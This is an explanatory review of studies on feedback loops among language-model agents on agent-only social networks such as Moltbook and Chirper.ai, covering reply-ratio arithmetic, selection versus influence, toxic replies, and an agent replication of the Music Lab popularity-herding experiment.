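# Feedback loops when many language model agents post and reply in shared public feeds

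## How one agent's post becomes another agent's prompt

A feedback loop can arise among language model agents when they read each other's posts in a public feed. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can read, remember and act. On a social platform, it acts by posting, replying and voting. A language model works by continuing the text it is given, called its prompt. When agents share a feed, each agent's prompt includes text that other agents wrote, and its own output becomes part of their prompts. A topic can spread this way through many accounts without anyone steering it, or the discussion can end after one comment.

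Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and can instruct it. Much of the evidence on shared feeds comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for agents that opened in January 2026. Most agents there run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that operators install on their own machines. The operator describes the agent in a few text files. One holds the persona, a written description of the agent's character and interests, and others hold working rules, long-term memory and a checklist of recurring tasks. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw inserts these files into the model's prompt on every turn. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of malicious posts on Moltbook, uses the term "delegated agency" for this arrangement, in which people write the instructions and automated systems carry them out among other agents.

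An agent's persona can greatly affect how much it writes. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. Four of them differed from a control agent only in the persona file, and the average length of their posts and comments ranged from 9 words to 261. Four others kept the default persona but ran on different models, and their averages ranged from 96 words to 216. Each condition had only one agent, so small differences could be chance. But the gap between 9 and 261 words is hard to attribute to chance, especially since it matches what the persona files prescribed.

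### One cycle

A feed is the ordered list of posts that a platform shows to an account. Moltbook groups posts into topic communities called submolts, which are like Reddit's subreddits, and can order a feed by Hot, New or Top. Votes serve as visible endorsements, and a submolt's owners and moderators can pin posts (*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, 2026).

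An agent visits the feed on a heartbeat, the schedule on which it wakes, reads and decides whether to act. Its operator enrols it by sending it a link to an instruction file. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reproduced an entry from that file for the agent's recurring checklist, under which the agent fetches Moltbook's current heartbeat instructions from the web and follows them. Some of the agent's instructions are therefore on Moltbook's server, where the platform can change them for every enrolled agent at once.

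Wilson and colleagues wrote their own version of the checklist and published it in full. A scheduler wakes the agent with a one-line prompt. The agent fetches its notifications and answers any comments on its own posts. It then requests the 25 newest posts, picks three and comments on them, solving a garbled arithmetic puzzle whenever the platform requires one before publishing. It upvotes posts and comments, follows agents it has upvoted several times, optionally writes a post, and records the time of the visit in a memory file.

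When the model writes a comment, it continues a text containing the operator's persona, the checklist and 25 posts by strangers. The comment lengthens a thread. An upvote adds one to a post's count and may move the post up the list under Hot or Top. A new post enters the New list at the top and pushes the oldest of the 25 off the bottom. The next agent to run fetches the changed list, so its model receives a different prompt.

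Reports differ on how often agents visit Moltbook. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, has said about every 30 minutes, while Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, gives four hours or more. The two figures may describe different things. OpenClaw's scheduler fires every 30 minutes by default, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), but the checklist entry that Willison copied on 30 January had the agent skip Moltbook unless four hours had passed since its last visit. Moltbook shortened that wait to 30 minutes on 5 February, during the fourteen days that Li studied, which makes it harder to detect an operator's intervention from irregular timing. Operators can also choose their own schedule. Wilson and colleagues woke their agents every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions each over the week.

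### Replies, votes and memory

This cycle has three separate loops. In the reply loop, one agent's post draws a comment, the comment appears in the author's notifications, and the author answers. Whether the author answers depends on the checklist. Until about 1 March 2026, Moltbook's own version had no step for checking one's posts for replies, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The missing step probably isn't the whole explanation, since the share of threads with a returning author did not rise in the four days they observed after Moltbook added it.

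Votes raise a post's ranking, so more agents see it and some of them vote for it too. A displayed vote count could also influence agents directly, even if the post's position never changed. An operator can remove the ranking effect unintentionally. Wilson's agents always requested the newest posts, so votes had no effect on which posts they fetched. On Moltbook as a whole, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's upvotes correlated with its number of comments (r = 0.317) and hardly at all with its length (r = 0.063), and they suspect a visibility loop. That is a reasonable guess, but a post that agents would have favoured anyway would also collect both votes and comments. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment in which researchers set the vote counts or positions themselves.

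In the memory loop, a single agent's files feed back into its own prompt. Suppose an agent records that a post about consciousness got forty upvotes. The next time the agent runs, that note is in its prompt, and the agent writes about consciousness again. This loop can outlast the others because the note remains after the post has left the feed.

Evidence for it on Moltbook is thin. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, but this can't be true of all of them, since OpenClaw provides a memory file and can keep one long session going between wakings. Wilson and colleagues compared four agents, two with memory and two without. Of the two cautious agents, which had to check each action before taking it, the one without memory posted in 11 submolts and the one with memory in 4. They suggest that memory ties an agent to familiar communities.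 But the two agents without this restriction showed the opposite pattern, posting in 5 submolts without memory and 8 with it. The study also didn't test whether past upvotes changed later posts.

### When a discussion grows

Some simple arithmetic shows when the reply loop sustains itself. Let n be the number of agents that read a post and p the chance that any one of them replies. The reply ratio, the average number of new posts that one post provokes, is

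R = n × p

Count every reply as a post that can itself draw replies. One post then brings R replies on average, those bring R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first post, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With 50 readers, small changes in p go a long way:

| Chance that a reader replies | R | Expected total of posts | Chance that the first post gets no reply |
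|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 1.8% | 0.9 | 10 | 40% |
| 3% | 1.5 | grows until readers or quotas run out | 22% |

Raising each agent's chance of replying from 1% to 1.8% makes the expected discussion five times as long, though the change would be hard to notice by watching any single agent. At 3%, the expected total passes 170 posts after ten rounds of replies. If each round takes one heartbeat, ten rounds take five hours with a 30-minute heartbeat and 40 hours with a four-hour one. Even at 3%, about 41% of discussions die out by chance, most of them early. The rest grow until they reach a limit. For instance, Moltbook's instructions introduced a cap of 100 comments per agent per day on 31 January 2026, which would hold 50 agents to 5,000 comments a day.

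The feed largely determines n. If every visit fetches the 25 newest posts, a post gets on average 25 × (visits ÷ posts) readers. According to Li, Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by the end of January, so a post would have stayed among the newest 25 for about 50 seconds. If 15,000 agents woke every four hours at random moments, about 52 of them would wake in that window. Waking them twice as often would not give each post more readers if the agents also posted twice as often. If posting grows faster than reading, n falls. This seems to have happened on Moltbook after 5 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts with any comment dropped from 90.1% to 32.0%, which they attribute to a sharp increase in the number of posts.

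A checklist can also fix p. The rate in Wilson's version is three comments for every 25 posts, an average of 12%, whatever the posts are about. With 52 readers, each post gets about six comments. These comments do not enter the list of newest posts, and an agent that follows this checklist sees them mainly as notifications. If they behaved like posts, R would be far above 1.

The model's worst simplification is using the same ratio for posts and comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of Moltbook posts drew no comments, close to the 61% that the model gives for R = 0.5. At that ratio, though, about 55% of the threads with comments should contain no reply to a comment, and they counted 85.6%. Their crawl missed some nested comments, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. A better model would need a much smaller ratio for comments than for posts.

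The formula also treats all readers as alike and independent. It leaves out personas that make some agents answer everything, votes that give some posts more readers, authors who return to a thread repeatedly, and operators who can tell an agent to reply at any time.

### Why accounts act in step

Agents often seem not to choose separately, although the arithmetic assumes they do. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents on Moltbook, records 4,332 comments on 11 posts in a submolt called crab-rave. That is 394 per post, compared with 2.4 in the submolt for general talk about agents. "Coordinated" here means only that accounts act in step. The count alone does not identify the cause, and there are at least four possibilities.

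One operator may control many accounts, which login and payment records would confirm or rule out. Without those records, the usual signs are near-identical texts, actions a fraction of a second apart, and accounts that stop posting at the same time. Li found four accounts that coordinated to within a second and wrote 32% of all comments in the data.

Public ownership records are weaker evidence, because one person can open many accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Zerhoudi and colleagues matched Moltbook profiles to 106,916 X handles and concluded that the platform had no bot farms, because only eight handles had more than one agent. That count doesn't rule out bot farms that use a separate handle for each agent, and 71.1% of the handles had a default picture and no description. According to Li, the security firm Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database that listed 1.5 million agents under about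 17,000 human accounts.

Agents can also write alike because they run on the same model, even if neither they nor their operators have had any contact. Researchers can test for this by changing only the model, or by checking whether agents that never read one another still write alike. When Wilson and colleagues gave different models the same default persona, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 posted only in the General submolt, while Qwen 3.6 Plus posted in six. However, a shared persona can produce the same kind of similarity as a shared model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62% of agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology, and they attribute such similarity to the models because it persisted through six changes to Moltbook's instructions. But those changes did not affect the operators' persona files, so an unedited default persona would explain the similarity about as well.

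Agents can also act alike because they react to the same visible signal. Many agents wake, find the same post at the top of the feed and reply to it independently. The signal can also be a line in the checklist they share. When the March version of Moltbook's checklist included a rule against posting merely because time had passed, daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616, though Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change. If a signal is the cause, agents that never saw it should not join in, and hiding it from a random half of the agents should keep that half from joining in.

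Showing that agents are communicating towards a joint aim takes the most evidence. They would have to exchange messages that set a goal, and their later actions would have to depend on those messages. Identical behaviour is weak evidence of this because the other causes also produce it easily. A division of labour is better evidence, for example if three agents agree that one will gather material, another will post it and the third will answer objections, and then do so. If their actions depend on the messages, blocking the messages should break the pattern. An investigator would still need the operators' prompts, because a person can script all of those roles in advance.

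Activity in a single thread can also have more than one cause. An operator with a hundred accounts can vote a post to the top of Hot, and agents with no connection to that operator may then reply because it is at the top. Evidence about the accounts that voted is therefore not enough to determine why the others replied.

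## Chirper.ai: a year of posts on an early agent-only network

Chirper.ai is an X-like social network on which every account is a language model agent. It opened in April 2023, almost three years before Moltbook, and gave researchers their first long record of agents reading and answering one another in public. Two studies of its first year report that agents that follow each other write alike and grow more alike over time. The growing similarity, if it holds, is evidence of a feedback loop, but the support for it is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

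### How Chirper ran an agent

A person created an agent on Chirper by writing a short description of its identity, interests and personality. According to *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025), the model then wrote the agent's backstory and profile from that description. (Other researchers use "backstory" for the person's original text.) The company handled everything else, choosing the models and putting the description inside its own system prompt, with instructions for the agent to decide for itself what to do and to build relationships with other accounts. Most sources describe creators as only watching after that, but Zhu and colleagues mention a feature that let creators send an agent to comment on a particular post.

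*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) describes each visit an agent made during the first 28 days. The software copied the most relevant entries from a database of the agent's background, past posts and actions into the prompt. The model then wrote a post or chose from a menu: search the web, search posts by keyword, or list posts that mentioned the agent, recent posts from accounts it followed, or trending posts on a topic. Next, the software showed the model 20 posts drawn at random from a pool of up to 50, with ten each from the agent's searches, its mentions, the accounts it followed, the popular posts and the whole site. The model picked one to three of the 20 and reacted to each, for instance by liking it, following its author or mentioning the author in a new post.

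This design could easily have produced a feedback loop between votes and visibility. If the pool was full and the ten popular posts were the same for everyone, each of those posts had a 40% chance of appearing in any agent's feed. For an agent with no searches and no mentions, the chance was 67%. Nobody knows how strong the loop was in practice, because researchers had no record of what each agent saw. In the reply loop, the problem was that agents often addressed accounts that did not exist. Zhu and colleagues checked 232,858 mentions of accounts missing from their crawl and found that all but 390 pointed to invented names.

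### Choosing similar contacts or becoming similar

Suppose one agent follows another, and both write about cats. The first may have followed the second because both already wrote about cats. This is selection, and it leads to homophily, the tendency of similar accounts to be connected. Or the first agent may have written about music until it followed the second and began reading its posts. This is influence. Only influence is feedback, because one agent's output has changed what another writes later. Selection can determine which posts an agent reads, but there is no loop unless reading them changes what it writes. A third possibility is that both agents changed for the same outside reason, such as a new model.

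In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) looked for selection and influence among 32,000 active agents, which wrote 7 million English posts between April 2023 and May 2024. They converted each post into a vector of 384 numbers, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and then averaged each agent's vectors. They measured the similarity of two agents as the cosine of the angle between their average vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

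Agents in the same community of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar to each other as to random agents outside it. To test for selection, Hashemi and Macy compared each agent's similarity to the accounts it followed with its similarity to those it did not, month by month. The ratio averaged 1.91. This is a ratio of average similarities, not of probabilities, although they describe it as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents. Their formula also doesn't restrict the averages to posts written before the follow, so the ratio may reflect some influence as well as selection.

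To test for influence, the researchers grouped connected pairs of agents by how long they had been connected. Over a year, the similarity of such pairs rose about sixfold. Matching backstories could explain this, so the researchers repeated the test on 4,805 agents without backstories, and similarity rose there too. Meanwhile, agents' posts drifted away from their backstories, which they had followed more closely at first. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023) found that in the platform's first three months, 58% of posts shared at least one keyword with the agent's self-description, compared with 10% for human accounts on Twitter.

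I would expect influence to produce all of this, but a change of model would produce it too.

Around July 2023, Chirper moved from OpenAI's GPT models to open-source ones. Pairs connected for a year must have formed in the first weeks, before the switch, and been measured near the end, after it. The agents without backstories also went through the switch, and without a persona they fell back on common subjects such as AI, cats, food and music. A comparison with pairs that never followed each other would help to separate the two explanations, but Hashemi and Macy do not report one. The sixfold rise in similarity is also odd. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so these pairs must have started at 0.17 or below, which is low for agents that supposedly followed each other because they were alike.

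Hashemi and Macy also tried to predict agents' opinions. Adding the posts and opinions of an agent's neighbours to its backstory raised the accuracy of predicting its stance towards humans from 83.1% to 85.3%, and its political leaning from 63.1% to 68.0%. With about 200 agents in each test set, that is about four more correct predictions for stance and ten more for political leaning. Selection alone would produce these gains, since an agent that follows like-minded accounts is easier to predict from those accounts. The two researchers call their work descriptive, not causal.

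### The study of gendered language

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, separate selection from influence more carefully. They began with 74,889 agents and more than 140 million posts, comments and reposts from May 2023 to April 2024. They kept only the original posts of English-language agents with at least 100 posts, which left 20,080 agents and about 1.56 million posts. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the language of each agent's combined posts for each week from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). On 1,000 human Twitter profiles, the same method matched the recorded gender 84% of the time.

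Individual agents' scores changed a lot from week to week, but in every week of the year, agents followed others with similar scores. This pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rewired the network while keeping each agent's number of contacts the same.

To measure selection, they modelled which unconnected pairs of agents gained a follow from one week to the next. In the first eight weeks, each additional standard deviation of difference between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. The effect then vanished, reversed slightly in weeks 17 to 32, and returned towards the end of the year.

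For influence, they modelled how an agent's score changed from one week to the next:

change in score = φ × (own score last week) + γ × (average score last week of the accounts it follows) + agent effect + week effect + error

The agent effect absorbs an agent's constant traits, including its persona. The week effect absorbs anything that shifts all agents equally in a given week, so a change of model should distort this estimate much less than the sixfold result, though it could still affect some agents more than others. After accounting for both effects, γ measures the influence of an agent's contacts.

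Agents can also influence each other at the same time, which makes γ hard to interpret. Fadaei and colleagues therefore ran a second version that uses only the part of the contacts' scores that can be predicted from the contacts' own contacts, leaving out any that the agent follows directly. Both versions give γ in standard deviations:

| Weeks | γ, simple version | γ, using contacts of contacts |
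|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| 9–16 | −0.02 | −0.79 (not significant) |
| 17–24 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| 25–32 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 33–40 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 41–48 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 49–52 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) |

Clear influence appears in only two of the seven windows. In both, φ is negative (−0.96 and −0.84) and much larger in magnitude than γ, so an agent with an unusually high score one week tends to drop back the next. This doesn't look like a loop in which small shifts build on each other, and some of the drop is probably noise in the weekly scores.

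The second version also assumes that contacts of contacts affect an agent only through the accounts it follows. Chirper's design makes this doubtful, because the feed that He and colleagues describe included popular and random posts from across the site, so an agent could read those more distant accounts directly. Followed accounts supplied at most ten of the 50 posts in the pool. This may be why *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) found no meaningful correlation between the posts of followed accounts and the posts that agents liked or commented on. That result is a problem for both year-long studies, which treat following as the channel of influence.

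### Toxic replies

Toxic language is a more direct test, because researchers can compare a reply with the post it answers. Hashemi and Macy found that 31% of agents on Chirper had written at least one post that Google's Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Toxic agents were only slightly more likely to follow each other than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation, Chirper scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 to 0.150 for comparable human networks.

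Zhu and colleagues found that on average 16.7% of the comments on an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% on other posts. Posts received about 4.2 comments each, so an abusive post drew roughly 0.7 abusive comments. If comments provoked further abuse at the same rate, the reply ratio for abuse would be below 1 and each outburst would fade. The influence of the abusive post itself is probably smaller than this figure suggests, since agents with hostile personas may seek out hostile posts. Most abusive comments (83%) were on posts that were not abusive, so an abusive post was not needed to provoke them.

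Coppolillo and colleagues argue that exposure to posts has a cumulative effect. The more posts an agent had commented on, the likelier it was to have written a toxic comment, and the chance approached 100% after 150 posts. But this would happen even if the posts had no influence. An agent with a fixed 3% chance of toxicity per comment has a 78% chance of at least one toxic comment after 50, and 99% after 150. Their comparison of toxic with non-toxic posts is more informative, and it showed the probability rising faster with toxic ones. It still can't rule out that agents already prone to toxicity chose toxic posts, because they counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it had commented on it. Explicit instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since about 68% of the agents they checked for toxic replies had no instruction to be toxic in their descriptions.

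To test one remedy, Hashemi and Macy asked each of 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether it would share one of those posts again. Half of the agents were first told to consider how the post could affect others' emotions, and they said they were 43% less willing to share it. Unlike the rest of the Chirper evidence, this was an experiment, but it measured only the agents' answers. It did not test whether they went on to post less toxic material or whether other agents then replied differently.

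### What later platforms changed

These results describe models that are now several generations old, so the rates of toxic language in particular are a poor guide to current agents. Nous-Capybara, an open model with 34 billion parameters, wrote 48% of the content in the data of Coppolillo and colleagues, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote another 35%. Fadaei and colleagues name Claude 3.7 as the main model during the period they studied, but this must be a mistake, because Anthropic released it ten months after their data ends.

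One company could alter the model, prompt and feed for every agent on Chirper, whereas operators on the later Moltbook network choose their own agents' models and personas.

The unanswered posts and absent authors that Zerhoudi and colleagues found on Moltbook also make the lasting ties on Chirper look less general. These findings don't refute slow influence, because in the gender study it became clear only after 32 weeks, and the first Moltbook datasets covered less time than that. Moltbook's later eight-month record is long enough to look for slow influence, but it is still observational. Separating influence from selection properly requires an experiment that randomly assigns what each agent sees.

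## An experiment with song recommendations: when popularity counts mislead agents

Researchers can separate influence from shared taste by running the same market several times and showing popularity counts in only some of the runs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with people choosing songs. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to language model agents. Most models followed the counts more than people had. When early choices skewed a market, agents were also much less reliable than people at correcting it.

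### The human original

The 2006 study, usually called Music Lab, ran on a website with 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers. Each participant saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands and could listen to any of them and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine isolated copies of the market, called worlds. In one, the independent world, participants saw only the names of bands and songs. In the other eight, the influence worlds, they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

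In the researchers' first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, the influence worlds showed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in every influence world than in the independent world, and different influence worlds produced different hits. Both effects were larger with the sorted list. The best songs in the independent world rarely did badly in the influence worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

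The comparison between grid and sorted list is weaker than the comparison between worlds, because the two experiments ran one after the other with different participants. *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (2006) reports that 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. The data are also old, but the basic effect persists. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 people viewed a market of images, added their own drawings, and preferred to build on the popular images.

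### Why human cascades fade

Salganik and colleagues compared the worlds at the end of the experiment. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) examined whether the song rankings in the influence worlds had been moving toward or away from the ranking in the independent world. He split each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, then used a rank correlation to compare each half's ranking with the independent world's. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

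The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. The average rose from about 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from about 0.57 to 0.66 with the sorted list. Because small samples are noisy, even random samples of independent downloads reached only 0.79 and 0.75, respectively, in the later half. Self-correction, the movement of popularity back towards independent judgement, was therefore almost complete with the grid but not with the sorted list. In the one world where the correlation fell, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that led all the other worlds.

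Van de Rijt's explanation is that a song's lead lasts only if the share of new choosers who pick it is at least as large as the share it already has. Suppose 15% of people would choose song A over song B if they saw no counts, but by chance 95% of the first choosers pick A. If the next people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so A's lead shrinks and later choosers see a weaker signal.

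The weight on the crowd matters a lot for how long this takes. Let w be that weight:

chance that the next person picks A = w × (A's current share) + (1 − w) × (A's share without influence)

For any w below 1, A's excess share eventually disappears. With a constant w, it shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−(1−w), where N is the number of choices so far. Between choice 30 and choice 720, the excess falls to 20% of its size if w is 0.5, but only to 73% if w is 0.9. Reaching 20% with w at 0.9 would take almost 300 million choices. A population that relies heavily on the counts can therefore correct itself too slowly for any experiment to detect.

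Permanent lock-in needs a steeper response to popularity than this, for example one where a slight lead attracts most of the next choosers. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) reports evidence that slight majorities sway people. Choices between two items could lock in when the pull of the majority was larger than the difference in quality, and they corrected themselves when it was smaller.

Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with 5,068 people and seven either-or questions. He gave the less appealing answer a false lead of about 93%, and the more appealing answer overtook it on all seven questions. In a separate condition, people could choose only among answers that two randomly selected earlier participants had picked, and the less appealing answer stayed ahead on two of the seven questions. That condition is closer to a feed, where an agent can vote only for posts on the page it fetched.

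### The same market with agents

Hashemi and colleagues used 48 new songs from Suno, a music generator, so that no model could have learned about them or their popularity in training. The agents read titles and lyrics instead of hearing the songs, and the lyrics were 131 to 172 words long. Each agent had a short persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres, and each took one turn. It first saw all 48 titles and picked exactly four songs whose lyrics it wanted to read. It then read those lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song to others. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

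The researchers ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents per world | Counts | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | hidden | random for each agent |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | shown at both steps | random for each agent |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | shown at both steps | highest count first |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Five of the 13 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

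These agents are much simpler than the ones on Chirper or Moltbook. They keep no memory, never return, and cannot write to one another, so only the counts, and the order based on them, pass from one agent to the next. The independent world shows how much agents agree just because they share a model, so any further change in the influence worlds must come from the counts or the order.

### Three measures

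A song's market share is its number of recommendations divided by all recommendations in its world. Its intrinsic appeal here means only its share in the independent world, which is how often agents on that model recommend it when they can't see what others did.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an influence world has moved from the independent one. With p for a song's share in the influence world and q for its share in the independent world, it is

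D = sum over all songs of p × ln(p / q)

The measure is zero when all the shares match, and it grows fastest when songs with very little appeal get a large share. The formula fails if a song has no independent recommendations, so Hashemi and colleagues first add half a recommendation to every song in both worlds.

Unpredictability measures how much the influence worlds differ from each other. For each song, the researchers take the absolute difference in market share between two worlds, average it over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds, and then average over the songs.

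Take a market with only three songs and two influence worlds:

| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second world | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The shares differ by 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so unpredictability is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. If the three songs had equal shares in the independent world, the first world's divergence, without the added half-recommendations, would be

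0.6 × ln 1.8 + 0.3 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.35 − 0.03 − 0.12 = 0.20

The second world's divergence would be about 0.07. Agents can also herd without making the outcome unpredictable. If both worlds had ended with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each would still diverge by 0.20, but unpredictability would be zero because the shares would be the same in both worlds.

Unpredictability is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the number of songs. Multiplying it by half that number gives the share of recommendations that would have to switch to a different song to make two worlds identical. In the example, which has three songs, this share is 0.27 × 1.5, or about 40%.

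The third measure is van de Rijt's test of self-correction, applied to the two halves of each world's recommendations.

### How far the agents moved

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices in both influence conditions. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Sorting the list increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models, by roughly 65%. The ratio to the human figure still fell, so human divergence must have risen much more, by a factor of between three and four.

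One likely reason is that people tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list. They did this even in the independent world, where the order was random, while most of the models chose about equally from all positions (results from other experiments are mixed on how much position matters to agents). Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the strong-influence figure probably overstates how much people respond to popularity itself. They did not test whether models still ignore position when counts are shown. Agents herded in the weak-influence world, though, where the order was random for every agent, so visible counts are enough to cause herding without sorting.

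The worlds also ended up very different from each other. With the sorted list, unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the models, compared with 0.0028 between random halves of the independent worlds. About 57% of recommendations would have to move to make two strong-influence worlds identical, compared with 7% for two independent groups. Every world for a given model had the same songs, starting counts and procedure for making personas, so most of that difference comes from which songs happened to get ahead early.

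Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. With the sorted list, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far as people. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

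The figure of nine times is only a rough comparison. The gap in unpredictability is much smaller, with non-reasoning models averaging a little over twice the human level and reasoning models only modestly above it. The nine-fold figure may be larger partly because of how KL divergence treats unpopular songs. Agents concentrated their recommendations on favourites much more than people did, even in the independent world, which left some songs with very little appeal. A song that goes from a 0.1% share to 10% adds 0.46 to the divergence, but one that goes from 2% to 10% adds only 0.16. An unpopular song that becomes a hit can therefore raise the divergence more among agents than among people. Sample size creates a smaller bias in the opposite direction. People made only about 830 downloads per influence world in the first experiment, while 720 agents could make up to 2,880 recommendations,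 and smaller counts are noisier, which inflates the human divergence.

The main pattern held under two changes to the set-up. In one, the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.7 for the eight non-reasoning models. Average divergence under strong influence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, so the higher temperature had not caused the herding.

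Agents on all 13 models then read 12 songs instead of four. Divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. Unpredictability fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201. Reading more songs helps, but an agent that reads a quarter of them still has to choose which ones from titles and counts, and a title like "Plastic Moons" reveals little about the song. The influence worlds displayed the counts both when agents chose songs to read and when they judged the lyrics, so the experiment can't show at which step the counts had more effect.

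### Early choices and missing corrections

Hashemi and colleagues also checked how well the first 30 agents in a world predicted the choices of the other 690. They compared this with how well the independent world predicted them. The table has both correlations for the strong-influence worlds, along with each model's score on a capability index. (For the independent world, the correlation covers all the choices in a world, including the first 30.)

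| Population | Reasoning model | Capability score | Correlation with independent shares | Correlation of first 30 with later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 48 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 39 | 0.831 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 35 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 24 | 0.674 | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 21 | 0.317 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5 nano | yes | 19 | 0.389 | 0.963 |
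| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 19 | 0.633 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | no | 14 | 0.151 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | no | 11 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 7 | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 7 | 0.177 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 6 | 0.425 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 1 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
| People (Music Lab) | – | – | 0.557 | 0.723 |

For every model, the early choices predicted the outcome better than what the model would have recommended on its own. In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, the first 30 agents' choices determined the outcome almost completely, and the model's own recommendations had very little to do with it.

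Under weak influence, early choices were still the better predictor for every model except GPT-5. Among people, by contrast, the first 30 participants predicted later downloads poorly (0.316), and the independent world predicted them well (0.740). Some of this contrast is noise, because 30 Music Lab participants made only about 35 downloads, spread over 48 songs, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Agents on one model also share tastes, so the first 30 would predict the rest to some extent even without visible counts. Neither point explains the Gemma result, since shared taste would also have raised the correlation with independent shares.

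The self-correction test gave no consistent result for agents. Popularity moved towards the independent ranking in some worlds and away from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. People had corrected themselves in 15 of 16 worlds. Hashemi and colleagues call the agents' behaviour a runaway cascade, meaning herding that reinforces itself and does not return to what independent judgement would favour, though they add that correction might still occur in a longer run. If agents put a weight of 0.9 on the crowd, as in the calculation above, 720 agents would be far too few to tell slow correction from none.

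An average change near zero also means different things for different models. Popularity among GPT-5 agents already followed their independent choices closely, so they had little to correct. Qwen3-Next agents had much to correct, but their final shares still had little relation to what they would have chosen alone.

### Do better models herd less?

The capability scores come from version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning, general problem-solving and work as an agent. Higher-scoring models diverged less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, which was just short of statistical significance. The correlation between score and unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline was −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence.

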